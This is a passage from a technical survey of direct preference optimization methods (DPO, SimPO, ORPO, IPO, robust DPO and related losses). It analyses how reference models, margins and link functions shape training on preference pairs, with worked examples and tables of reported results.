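Length normalization changes how DPO adds up the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, but keeps the reference model. CPO, ORPO and SimPO drop the reference model, and SimPO adds a constant margin. The reference model and the margin are separate terms in the general formula, but they have much the same effect. Both set how large the gap between two answers must become before the pair loses its influence on training.

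### What the reference does in the loss

The DPO loss for one pair can be regrouped so that the trained model's log-probabilities come first:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]-\gamma_{\text{ref}}\Big),\qquad \gamma_{\text{ref}}=\beta\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

An appendix to *SimPO* points out that, in this form, the reference is a margin that differs from pair to pair. The reference model is frozen, so $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$ is constant for each pair and has no gradient. DPO therefore has no separate term that keeps the model close to the reference. The reference only changes how much weight each pair gets.

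Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that the SFT model's log-probability is −200 for the preferred answer and −220 for the dispreferred answer. Then $\gamma_{\text{ref}} = 2$, and the pair's weight drops below 0.5 once the trained model's gap exceeds 20. Swapping the two values gives $\gamma_{\text{ref}} = -2$, and the weight drops below 0.5 once the gap exceeds −20. At that point the trained model still gives the dispreferred answer a far higher probability.

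DPO's implicit reward often ranks a pair of responses correctly when the model's own probabilities do not. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with $\beta = 0.1$. The implicit reward ranked 72 percent of held-out pairs correctly, but the model's probabilities ranked only 50 percent correctly. *SimPO* treats this mismatch as a flaw in DPO, because a model generates text from its probabilities, not its implicit reward.

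The mismatch may not be a flaw. The optimal policy multiplies the reference's probability by a function of the reward, so a good but unusual answer may rightly stay less probable than a mediocre common one. Better ranking also did not bring better answers in Liu and colleagues' runs, where lowering $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.005 raised the ranking accuracy of the probabilities from 61 to 70 percent but reduced the LC win rate from 16.3 to 12.4 percent.

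### What dropping it saves

Standard DPO code keeps the reference model in memory and runs both answers through it at every training step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that dropping it saves 70 to 140 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model, or one to two bytes per parameter. The saving is smaller as a share of total memory, because the trained model also needs memory for gradients, optimizer state and activations. *SimPO* reports that, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on eight H100 GPUs, its reference-free method took about 20 percent less time and used about 10 percent less memory per GPU than standard DPO.

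DPO can save the same memory by computing the reference's log-probabilities once, before training. These never change on a fixed dataset, so one can store two numbers per pair and unload the reference. *SimPO* acknowledges this in a footnote but adds that it is not standard practice. Precomputing also saves time when training lasts several epochs. It is less convenient when the model keeps generating new answers, since the reference has to score each of them.

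### Removing the reference: CPO

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) developed CPO for machine translation. With $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ for the trained model's log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred answers, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(\ell_w-\ell_l)\big)+\lambda\,\ell_w\Big]$$

The first term is DPO with $\gamma_{\text{ref}}$ set to zero for every pair, and the second is an SFT term. Liu and colleagues show what the first term optimizes by itself. If the reference is constant, the KL penalty reduces to the negative entropy of the trained model plus a constant, and the RLHF objective becomes

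$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]+\beta\,H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $H$ is the entropy. The objective still discourages the model from collapsing onto one answer, but it no longer favors text that the SFT model considers plausible.

Liu and colleagues trained the Mistral model with this loss and no SFT term to isolate the effect of the reference, tuning $\beta$ separately for each loss. The LC win rate was 12.8, compared with 16.3 for DPO, and answers were twice as long as DPO's. They also tried using the SFT model's probability for the answer without its prompt as the reference. This gave a win rate of 13.6 and answers only 8 percent longer than DPO's. Much of the reference's effect on length therefore seems to come from correcting for how probable a text is in general.

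The best $\beta$ was 100 without a reference model and 0.01 with one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the higher entropy prevents degeneration. At $\beta = 100$, a pair's weight also falls to 0.12 once the log-probability gap reaches 0.02, so training nearly stops on a pair as soon as the order is right. A large $\beta$ can therefore limit how far the model moves even without a reference model.

Published reference-free methods all add something to compensate for the missing reference, as CPO does with its SFT term.

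### ORPO's odds ratio

ORPO, by Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), compares odds instead of probabilities. Write $p_i = \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)^{1/|y_i|}$ for the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log p_w-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w}-\log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right)$$

The first term trains the model to imitate the preferred answer, so ORPO can start from a pretrained model without a separate SFT stage. *SimPO* nonetheless got better results when it started ORPO from an SFT model.

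The bound by Zhao and colleagues, which relates ORPO to a length-normalized logistic loss without a reference, follows from the shape of the log-odds. As a function of $\log p$, the log-odds have slope $1/(1-p)$. The slope grows with $p$, so the curve is convex and never falls below its tangents. Taking the tangent at the dispreferred answer gives

$$\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w}-\log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1-p_l}\big(\log p_w-\log p_l\big)$$

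The bound follows because $-\log\sigma$ is decreasing, and $1/(1-p_l)$ replaces $\beta$. The tangent argument also covers wrongly ranked pairs, which Zhao and colleagues' proof leaves out.

ORPO's preference loss is close to this bound only when the answers have similar probabilities. With $p_l = 0.5$ and $p_w = 0.6$, the left side is 0.41 and the right side is 0.36. Raising $p_w$ to 0.9 makes them 2.20 and 1.18. At $p_l = 0.5$, the factor $1/(1-p_l)$ is 2, which happens to fall in the range of 2 to 2.5 that SimPO usually uses for $\beta$. In ORPO, however, the factor isn't set directly and changes as the model trains.

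### Constant and pair-dependent margins

SimPO's loss subtracts a constant $\gamma$ from the gap between the two answers' scores, each of which is $\beta$ times the answer's average log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y_w)-s_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y_l)-\gamma\big)\Big]$$

The margin $\gamma$ is the scaled gap at which a pair's weight is 0.5. It is not a hard requirement, because the logistic link has no cutoff. A wrongly ranked pair with a wide gap has a weight near 1 with or without the margin. If a pair is correctly ranked with a wide gap, the margin multiplies its weight by nearly $e^\gamma$, which is about 5 for $\gamma = 1.6$. The margin therefore mainly prolongs training on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

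To compare margins across settings, one has to divide by $\beta$, which gives the required gap in average log-probability per token. These are the values that *SimPO* chose for each setup:

| Setup | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | $\gamma/\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| Mistral instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 |
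| Llama 3 instruct, pairs labeled by a stronger reward model | 10 | 3.0 | 0.30 |

A gap of 0.80 requires the preferred answer's mean token probability to be 2.2 times the other's, and a gap of 0.12 requires it to be 1.13 times. Setting $\gamma$ to zero lowered the LC win rate by 4.7 points on the Mistral base model, where the margin chosen was largest, and by 1.2 points on the instruct model, where it was smallest. As $\gamma$ increased, the ranking of held-out pairs improved steadily, but the win rate rose and then fell. Larger margins also lowered the average log-likelihood of preferred answers.

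A constant margin treats a narrow preference and a clear one alike. ODPO, which Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) proposed, keeps DPO's reference and subtracts an offset that depends on the pair:

$$\Delta_r=\alpha\, f\big(\text{score}(x,y_w)-\text{score}(x,y_l)\big)$$

The function $f$ is increasing, and $\alpha$ scales the offset. With $f(z)=z$ and $\alpha=0.5$, a pair with scores of 9 and 3 gets an offset of 3, and a pair with scores of 6 and 5 gets 0.5. Their initial weights are 0.95 and 0.62, whereas DPO gives both 0.5. ODPO needs numerical scores, so it can't use a dataset that only records which answer won.

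Some margins can be rewritten as a change of reference. If a margin has the form $h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)$, subtracting it from DPO's scaled gap is the same as replacing the reference by

$$\pi'(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{h(x,y)/\beta}$$

For ODPO with $f(z)=z$, $h$ is $\alpha$ times the score, and $\pi'$ is the optimal RLHF policy for that reward. This version of ODPO is therefore DPO with a reference that has already been optimized for the scores. R-DPO's length penalty corresponds to a reference tilted toward short answers, a point also made in *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar, 2025).

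### SimPO's margin as a reference

Zhao and colleagues apply the same idea to SimPO. Define the per-token gap of a model as the difference between the average log-probabilities of the two answers:

$$g_\theta=\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

and define $g_{\text{ref}}$ in the same way for the reference. Length-normalized DPO then has the loss $-\log\sigma(\beta g_\theta-\beta g_{\text{ref}})$. Now imagine a model $\pi_\gamma$ whose per-token gap is $\gamma/\beta$ on every training pair. Using it as the reference gives

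$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta g_\theta-\beta\cdot\frac{\gamma}{\beta}\Big)=-\log\sigma(\beta g_\theta-\gamma)$$

which is SimPO's loss. SimPO is thus length-normalized DPO with an imagined reference that ranks every pair correctly by the same amount.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that SimPO's margin stands in for the missing reference model, which would explain why a margin helps SimPO but did not help DPO in their runs. The algebra is exact, but it can't establish why SimPO works, because it can be read in either direction, and *SimPO* uses the same regrouping to describe DPO's reference model as a margin.

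The imagined model may not exist for every dataset. If a dataset ranks answer A over B, B over C and A over C for the same prompt, the gap between A and C must be the sum of the other two gaps, so the three gaps can't all be equal. This conflict doesn't arise when each prompt has only one pair.

Tutunov and colleagues try to derive SimPO from DPO's derivation by replacing the reference model with a general prior. The prior they need contains the trained model raised to the power $1-1/|y|$, so it changes during training. Their derivation of the optimal policy assumes a fixed prior, so it doesn't show that SimPO solves the same kind of reward problem. Zhao and colleagues avoid this difficulty by starting from a loss that is already length-normalized.

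### Mixing the two references

If SimPO and length-normalized DPO differ only in their reference, one can also choose a reference between them. Zhao and colleagues blend the two models geometrically:

$$\pi_{\alpha,\gamma}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha}\,\pi_\gamma(y\mid x)^{1-\alpha},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1$$

The loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta g_\theta-\alpha\beta g_{\text{ref}}-(1-\alpha)\gamma\Big)$$

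Setting $\alpha=0$ gives SimPO and $\alpha=1$ gives length-normalized DPO. For values in between, the threshold for each pair is a weighted average of the SFT model's scaled gap and the constant $\gamma$.

Take $\beta=10$, $g_\theta=0.30$ and $\gamma=2$, so that the imagined model has a per-token gap of 0.20. The table compares a pair on which the SFT model's gap is 0.10 with one on which it is −0.10:

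| $\alpha$ | Argument of $\sigma$, $g_{\text{ref}}=0.10$ | Weight | Argument of $\sigma$, $g_{\text{ref}}=-0.10$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SimPO) | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0.27 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 | 0.18 | 3 + 0.5 − 1 = 2.5 | 0.08 |
| 1 (length-normalized DPO) | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0.12 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0.02 |

SimPO gives both pairs the same weight because the trained model's gap is the same for each. Length-normalized DPO gives the second pair much less weight because the model has already moved further from the reference model on that pair. Mixing the two methods keeps part of this difference in weight.

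The blend needs a normalizing constant to be a probability distribution, and that constant cancels in a length-normalized loss only if both answers are equally long. The formula above omits the constant, so it treats the blend as a score. Zhao and colleagues define $\pi_\gamma$ by a per-token gap of $\gamma$, but the loss they print contains $\gamma$ where that definition would give $\beta\gamma$. With their reported setting of $\beta=10$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the per-token gap is 0.1 if their code follows the definition and 0.01 if it follows the printed loss.

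### How strong the reference should be

Liu and colleagues varied both the strength of the constraint and the reference itself. They trained two 7-billion-parameter SFT models on UltraFeedback for three epochs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. With the SFT model as its own reference, the LC win rates were:

| $\beta$ | Mistral | Tülu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before DPO | 7.6 | 8.5 |
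| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | degenerate |

The best values of $\beta$ were five to ten times smaller than the 0.1 that earlier recipes used. A comparison that keeps DPO's $\beta$ at 0.1 can therefore make a reference-free method look better than it is. But the best values were also close to ones that failed. Halving $\beta$ from 0.02 to 0.01 left the Tülu model worse than it was before training.

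One reason is that the constraint applies to the whole answer, so it doesn't stop large changes to single tokens. With a small $\beta$, a few tokens lost a lot of probability. The end-of-text token lost the most among frequent tokens, which helps explain why answers grew longer as $\beta$ fell.

Liu and colleagues then replaced the reference with a stronger model, either Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 or Llama 3 70B Instruct. The table gives the win rate at the best $\beta$ for each combination:

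| Trained model | Itself as reference | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Tülu 2 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

They conclude that a stronger reference helps if it is similar enough to the trained model. The Mistral models share a base model, while Tülu 2 comes from Llama 2. Mistral gained a substantial 4 points, but Tülu's gain of 0.7 points is within the run-to-run variation that Zhou and colleagues measured on the same benchmark. Two trained models and two references are also too few to establish what makes a reference compatible.

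When a stronger reference model helped, the best $\beta$ was 1.0, about 50 to 100 times larger than with the SFT model as the reference. Mistral scored 20.3, close to the reference's own 20.6. This looks partly like distillation, in which the trained model learns the stronger model's relative probabilities, so the preference labels may account for less of the improvement.

### References that change during training

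Some methods update the reference during training instead of choosing a better one at the start. TR-DPO, by Gorbatovski and colleagues (2024), either periodically replaces the reference with the current model or gradually moves the reference toward it. sDPO, by Kim and colleagues (2024), trains on one portion of the preference data at a time and uses the resulting model as the reference for the next portion. Liu and colleagues cite TR-DPO as evidence that updating the reference helps. Zhao and colleagues left both methods out of their experiments.

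Copying the trained model into the reference resets every log-ratio to zero. A pair whose weight had dropped to 0.12 returns to 0.5, and training pushes its answers apart again. If each stage reached its optimum for the same reward $r$, two stages would give

$$\pi_2\;\propto\;\pi_1e^{r/\beta}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{2r/\beta}$$

This is the optimum of a single stage with half the $\beta$. In general, $K$ stages at $\beta$ are equivalent to one stage at $\beta/K$. The equivalence is approximate in practice because real training does not reach these optima and sDPO uses different pairs at each stage. Still, a fair test of an updated reference should compare it with plain DPO at a smaller $\beta$, particularly since Liu and colleagues found that the usual 0.1 was too large.

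### What is lost without a reference

Without a reference model, the loss can't measure how far the model has moved from its starting point. Suppose both answers in a pair have 300 tokens. With DPO at $\beta=0.01$, the pair's weight falls to 0.12 once the log-probability gap has grown by 200, wherever it started. With SimPO at $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1.6$, the weight falls to 0.12 when the per-token gap reaches 1.8. If that gap starts at +0.5, the total gap has to grow by 390, and if it starts at −0.5, by 690. SimPO therefore gives the most weight to the pairs that the SFT model ranked most wrongly, including any with wrong labels.

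Without a reference model, the learning rate and the length of training have to limit how far the model drifts from the SFT model. *SimPO* reports that a small learning rate and varied data kept the KL divergence from the SFT model reasonably small, but acknowledges that the model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that SimPO can be less stable than DPO under aggressive training.

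A learning-rate trial on Llama 3 8B Instruct shows the cost of going too far. The table lists SimPO's scores on AlpacaEval 2, on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge:

| Learning rate | LC win rate | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| 4e-7 | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| 5e-7 | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| 1e-6 | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

The highest learning rate gave the best chat score but lowered the GSM8K score by 21 points. Gemma 2 9B had no such drop. Its GSM8K score was 87.4 before training and between 87.4 and 88.3 after training at three learning rates. The trial has no matching sweep for DPO, so it shows that SimPO can be sensitive to the learning rate but not that it is more sensitive than DPO.

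A reference model doesn't reliably prevent this kind of damage either. In the main experiments of *SimPO*, which tuned each method's learning rate, DPO lowered Llama 3 Instruct's GSM8K score from 68.7 to 49.8, and SimPO lowered it to 50.7. The two methods were also within a point of each other on the Mistral base model. SimPO scored 5 points lower than DPO on Mistral Instruct and 7 points lower on the Llama 3 base model.

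There is less evidence on when to stop training. When Zhao and colleagues trained for three epochs instead of one and retuned both methods, DPO gained 5.7 points of LC win rate and SimPO gained 0.4. The extra epochs did not make SimPO collapse, but a chat score alone would not show a loss like the one on GSM8K.

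## The loss function: logistic, squared, hinge and pointwise forms

The reference model and the margin set the gap at which a pair's influence fades. The shape of the link function determines whether training keeps widening a gap that is already large, stops at a target, or narrows it. In this section, $z=\beta(\rho_w-\rho_l)$ is the scaled gap between the two answers of a pair.

### Three losses of one gap

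In the Generalized Preference Optimization (GPO) framework of Tang and colleagues, the links of DPO, IPO and SLiC are:

$$f_{\text{logistic}}(z)=\log(1+e^{-z}),\qquad f_{\text{squared}}(z)=(z-1)^2,\qquad f_{\text{hinge}}(z)=\max(0,\,1-z)$$

All three losses come from binary classification, where they are used in logistic regression, least squares and support vector machines, respectively. The table lists the push on the gap, $-f'(z)$. A positive value widens the gap and a negative one narrows it.

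| Scaled gap $z$ | Logistic (DPO) | Squared (IPO) | Hinge (SLiC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 12 | 1 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 6 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −8 | 0 |

The learning rate can absorb a constant factor, so the useful comparison is within each column. Once a pair is in the right order, the logistic loss keeps increasing the margin with a shrinking gradient, the hinge loss's gradient drops to zero at a margin of 1, and the squared loss's gradient reverses past its target margin. On badly misordered pairs, the squared loss's gradient is six times as large as at the start of training, so a few such pairs, some of which may be mislabeled, can dominate a batch.

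GPO also yields losses that no earlier preference method used. One is the Savage loss, $1/(1+e^z)^2$. Its gradient magnitude is only 0.01 at $z=-5$, so the pairs that the model ranks most wrongly have little effect on training. Tang and colleagues list it among the convex losses, but a bounded decreasing function can't be convex.

The same $\beta$ doesn't mean the same constraint under each link. Near $z=0$, a smooth loss is approximately

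$$f(0)+f'(0)\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\rho_w-\rho_l]+\frac{f''(0)\,\beta^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\rho_w-\rho_l)^2\big]$$

The middle term separates the answers, and the last term keeps the model near the reference. Tang and colleagues measure the relative strength of this constraint by $\beta\,|f''(0)/f'(0)|$. This is $\beta/2$ for DPO's logistic loss and $\beta$ for IPO's squared loss, so early in training DPO needs about twice IPO's $\beta$ for the same constraint.

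### What each loss learns from repeated comparisons

Suppose many people compare the same two answers and a share $p$ of them prefers the first. Training then minimizes $p\,f(z)+(1-p)\,f(-z)$, and the best gap depends on the link:

| Share preferring the first answer | Logistic | Squared | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 | 1 or more |

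The logistic column is the log-odds of the preference, $\log(p/(1-p))$. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the general case. The squared column is $2p-1$, and the hinge column shows only which answer the majority preferred. All the gaps are positive, so with enough data on this pair the three losses rank the answers in the same order and differ only in how far they separate them.

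When an answer has many competitors, the squared loss scores it by its average win rate against them. The score therefore depends on which models wrote the competitors, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the IPO optimum as an explicit function of this sampling distribution. An answer that wins 90 percent of comparisons against a weak model's answers and 50 percent against a strong model's has an average win rate of 70 percent if the competitors are evenly mixed, but 54 percent if nine in ten come from the strong model. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the logistic loss recovers the same reward differences from either mix.

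### IPO's argument against the logistic loss

The infinite entry in the table is the reason for IPO. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, start from an objective that uses preference probabilities directly:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

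Here $\mu$ is the distribution of competing answers, $\tau$ corresponds to $\beta$, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and $\Psi$ is the log-odds, this objective has the same optimum as RLHF and DPO.

Log-odds rise faster as a preference probability approaches 1. They rise by 0.41 between 0.5 and 0.6, and by 2.3 between 0.99 and 0.999. At 1 they are infinite, while the KL divergence from moving all probability onto one of two equally likely answers is only $\log 2 = 0.69$. No finite $\tau$ makes the KL penalty large enough to offset infinite log-odds, so DPO's optimum gives the losing answer zero probability however strong the regularization.

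IPO sets $\Psi(p)=p$, which can't exceed 1. If two answers are equally likely under the reference and one is always preferred, the optimal probability of the preferred answer is $\sigma(1/(2\tau))$. This is 0.99 at $\tau=0.1$, 0.62 at $\tau=1$ and 0.51 at $\tau=10$, so $\tau$ again controls the distance from the reference.

The squared loss follows from treating each comparison as two regression examples. With $h=\rho_w-\rho_l$, the recorded order has the target $1/\tau$ and the reverse order has the target 0:

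$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(h-\tfrac1\tau\big)^2+h^2\Big]=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2+\text{constant}$$

Tang and colleagues' version puts the target at $1/\beta$, so their $\beta$ is twice Azar and colleagues' $\tau$.

Azar and colleagues tested the argument on toy problems and did not train a language model. In one problem, there were three possible answers, each pair had one recorded comparison, and the comparisons formed a consistent ranking. DPO put all the probability on the top answer at every $\tau$. IPO did not; at $\tau=1$, its loss is lowest when the answers, from first to last in the ranking, have probabilities of roughly 45, 32 and 23 percent.

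### Finite data and early stopping

People's preferences are rarely unanimous, but datasets make them look that way. As *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) notes, a dataset commonly has one pair of answers per prompt, and a single comparison always looks certain. Even if the true probability of preferring one answer is 0.8, three independent comparisons all agree 52 percent of the time. A model flexible enough to fit every pair separately would therefore have an infinite DPO optimum on almost any real dataset. The same applies when a rejected answer appears only once and so never wins, which Azar and colleagues consider the more common problem.

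Training may not get near that optimum. Training on the toy problem ran for 18,000 steps of nine comparisons, so each of the three pairs came up about 54,000 times, whereas language models usually train on each pair one to three times. The gradient of the logistic loss also shrinks exponentially as the scaled gap grows. With plain gradient descent on an isolated pair, each further unit of scaled gap takes nearly three times as many steps as the one before. Pairs also share parameters, so similar prompts with conflicting labels limit one another's gaps.

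Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can curb the overfitting. They also suggest that RLHF overfits less because practitioners regularize the reward model and its scores stay finite. The argument for IPO should therefore matter most with a small dataset, many epochs or a very small $\beta$. With one epoch on tens of thousands of varied pairs, I expect the choice of $\beta$ and learning rate to matter more.

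### What a target gap leaves open

IPO limits the gap between two log-ratios, which is a weaker constraint than keeping each answer's probability near the reference, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out. Suppose the data compare only two of three possible answers and the loss has a target ratio of 3 to 1 for those two. Probabilities of 75, 25 and 0 percent meet that target, and so do 3, 1 and 96 percent. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that a policy can minimize the IPO loss in such a case and still have an unbounded KL divergence from the reference.

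A fixed target can also leave the two answers ranked in the wrong order. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that this happens when the reference model favors the dispreferred answer by more than the target. At $\tau=0.1$ the target is 5, so if the reference gives the dispreferred answer a log-probability 20 higher than the preferred one, IPO's loss reaches zero while the trained model still favors the dispreferred answer by 15. DPO would keep increasing the preferred answer's relative probability, though only weakly.

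The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* describes IPO as free of a preference model. Its derivation is, but the trained policy still gives each answer one score, and differences between scores must add up. If 80 percent of people prefer A to B and 80 percent prefer B to C, the Bradley-Terry model requires 94 percent to prefer A to C. If only 80 percent do, no set of scores fits all three figures, even though the ranking is consistent. Wills and colleagues measure such violations by summing the log-odds around triangles of answers, and show that a larger model can't remove them. Their test of what score differences can represent also applies to other losses, so changing the link function doesn't remove the restriction.

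### Tests of the link alone

Tang and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained summarization models with the three losses above and three others, varying $\beta$ over several orders of magnitude and using two learning rates. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the ground truth and evaluated a checkpoint every 2,000 steps for 20,000 steps.

Every loss produced a similar curve, with quality rising and then falling as the model moved away from the reference. The peaks were about equally high and came at similar KL divergences, but at different values of $\beta$: around 1 for the squared and truncated squared losses and around 10 for most others. A comparison at a single $\beta$ could therefore favor either group. In a second test, in which a PaLM 2 model judged 2,000 summaries, the losses again performed about equally well, and $\beta$ mattered more than the choice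 of loss.

Six of the seven people who proposed IPO also wrote this paper, so its failure to find an advantage for IPO's squared loss is fairly convincing. But it covers only one task, with short answers. *RainbowPO* tested the squared loss on a chat benchmark, and the section on that paper gives the result.

The original results for SLiC-HF don't isolate the effect of the hinge, because Zhao and colleagues applied it to plain log-probabilities and added an SFT term. With their margin of 1, the ranking term has no effect once the preferred answer is 2.7 times as probable as the other. On Reddit summaries, contrasting two answers worked far better than imitating the better one. A ranking model preferred a 770-million-parameter model's output to human references 45 percent of the time before this training, 83 percent after it, and 52 percent after further imitation of the preferred answers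 instead. Sampling new answers from the SFT model and ranking them raised the 83 percent to 86. The hinge's cutoff did not prevent summaries from growing steadily longer when the model was trained directly on the human comparisons.

### Losses for mislabelled pairs

Annotators sometimes choose the wrong answer, and DPO then gives a pair its largest weight exactly when the model disagrees with the bad label. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped at random, one can correct the loss for it. Write $L$ for the DPO loss with the recorded order and $L'$ for the loss with the order reversed. Conservative DPO (cDPO) and robust DPO (rDPO) use

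$$L_{\text{cDPO}}=(1-\varepsilon)L+\varepsilon L',\qquad L_{\text{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)L-\varepsilon L'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, introduced the second form. Their gradient weights simplify to $\sigma(-z)-\varepsilon$ for cDPO and $\sigma(-z)+\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ for rDPO. With 10 percent of labels flipped, they are:

| Scaled gap for the recorded order | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
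|---|---|---|---|
| −2.2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.03 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.13 |

Suppose the data contain ten copies of a pair whose true preference is certain, one of them with a flipped label, and the model favors the better answer by a margin of 2.2. Under DPO, the nine correct labels each have a weight of 0.10 towards widening the margin, and the flipped label has a weight of 0.90 towards narrowing it, so they cancel and training stops there. cDPO stops earlier, at a margin of 1.5. Under rDPO, at a margin of 2.2, the nine correct labels together contribute about 2.02 and the flipped one subtracts 1.03, which leaves 0.10 per copy, the same weight DPO would have with clean labels. Chowdhury and colleagues prove the general result that, averaged over random flips, the rDPO loss equals the DPO loss on clean data.

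None of the three losses reverses the preference order here. Random flips below 50 percent shrink the ideal gap without changing its sign, and cDPO shrinks it further, much as a larger $\beta$ would. rDPO undoes the shrinkage, which had helped limit overfitting. Its weight never falls below 0.125 in this example, so the loss has no minimum if the model trains repeatedly on a single pair. The objection behind IPO, that gaps can grow without limit, therefore applies more strongly to rDPO than to DPO.

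The guarantee for rDPO assumes a known flip rate $\varepsilon$, a log-linear policy and an SFT model that covers the relevant answers well. Its error bound grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 1.25 at 10 percent flips and 5 at 40 percent. Since the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, matching the bound for clean data takes about 1.6 times as many pairs at 10 percent flips and 25 times as many at 40 percent. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues tune the flip rate by cross-validation. In their experiments on film reviews and Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogues, rDPO handled noisy labels better than DPO and cDPO.

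They added that noise by flipping labels at random, so the tests matched the assumption. Annotators' shared taste for long answers is not random, and no single flip rate corrects it. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) instead adds a parameter $\beta'$ that reweights pairs. Its default is 1, though the best value may vary between datasets. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) found that matching a reward model's score gaps (covered under weighting) did significantly better than DPO and IPO on biased data, and about as well as earlier direct methods on unbiased data.

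### Other divergences

One can also change the score that enters the link by changing the penalty in the RLHF objective. With $u=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ and a convex function $\varphi$, an $f$-divergence is the average of $\varphi(u)$ over the reference model's answers. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero shows that the reward is $\beta\varphi'(u)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels within a pair. The KL divergence has $\varphi(u)=u\log u$, which gives DPO's log-ratio. The method f-DPO uses other choices of $\varphi$, and Raheja and Pochhi describe the effect as a trade-off between concentrating on a few good answers and covering many.

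Chi-squared preference optimization combines the KL penalty with a $\chi^2$ penalty, for which $\varphi(u)=\tfrac12(u-1)^2$. Up to a constant, the score becomes

$$\beta\,(u+\log u)$$

An answer that is 7.4 times as probable as under the reference scores $9.4\beta$ instead of DPO's $2\beta$. A much smaller rise in probability therefore produces the same gap in scores, which discourages large rises. An answer at a twentieth of its reference probability scores $-2.95\beta$, almost the same as DPO's $-3\beta$. The ratio $u$ is hard to work with for long texts because a log-ratio of 20 means $u$ is about 485 million.

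The theory behind these changes relies on assumptions that a typical dataset does not fully meet. *SquareχPO* (2025), a private and robust version of the chi-squared method, assumes that the reference gives every possible answer a positive probability. Its Bradley-Terry setting also requires bounded rewards, while a second setting allows cyclic preferences. Wills and colleagues' risk bounds for DPO assume finite log-odds, which rules out the deterministic preferences that motivated IPO.

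### Pairwise and pointwise objectives

All the links so far act on a difference between two scores. Such a pairwise objective doesn't change if both scores rise by the same amount. A pointwise objective scores each answer separately and compares it with a fixed or shared reference point:

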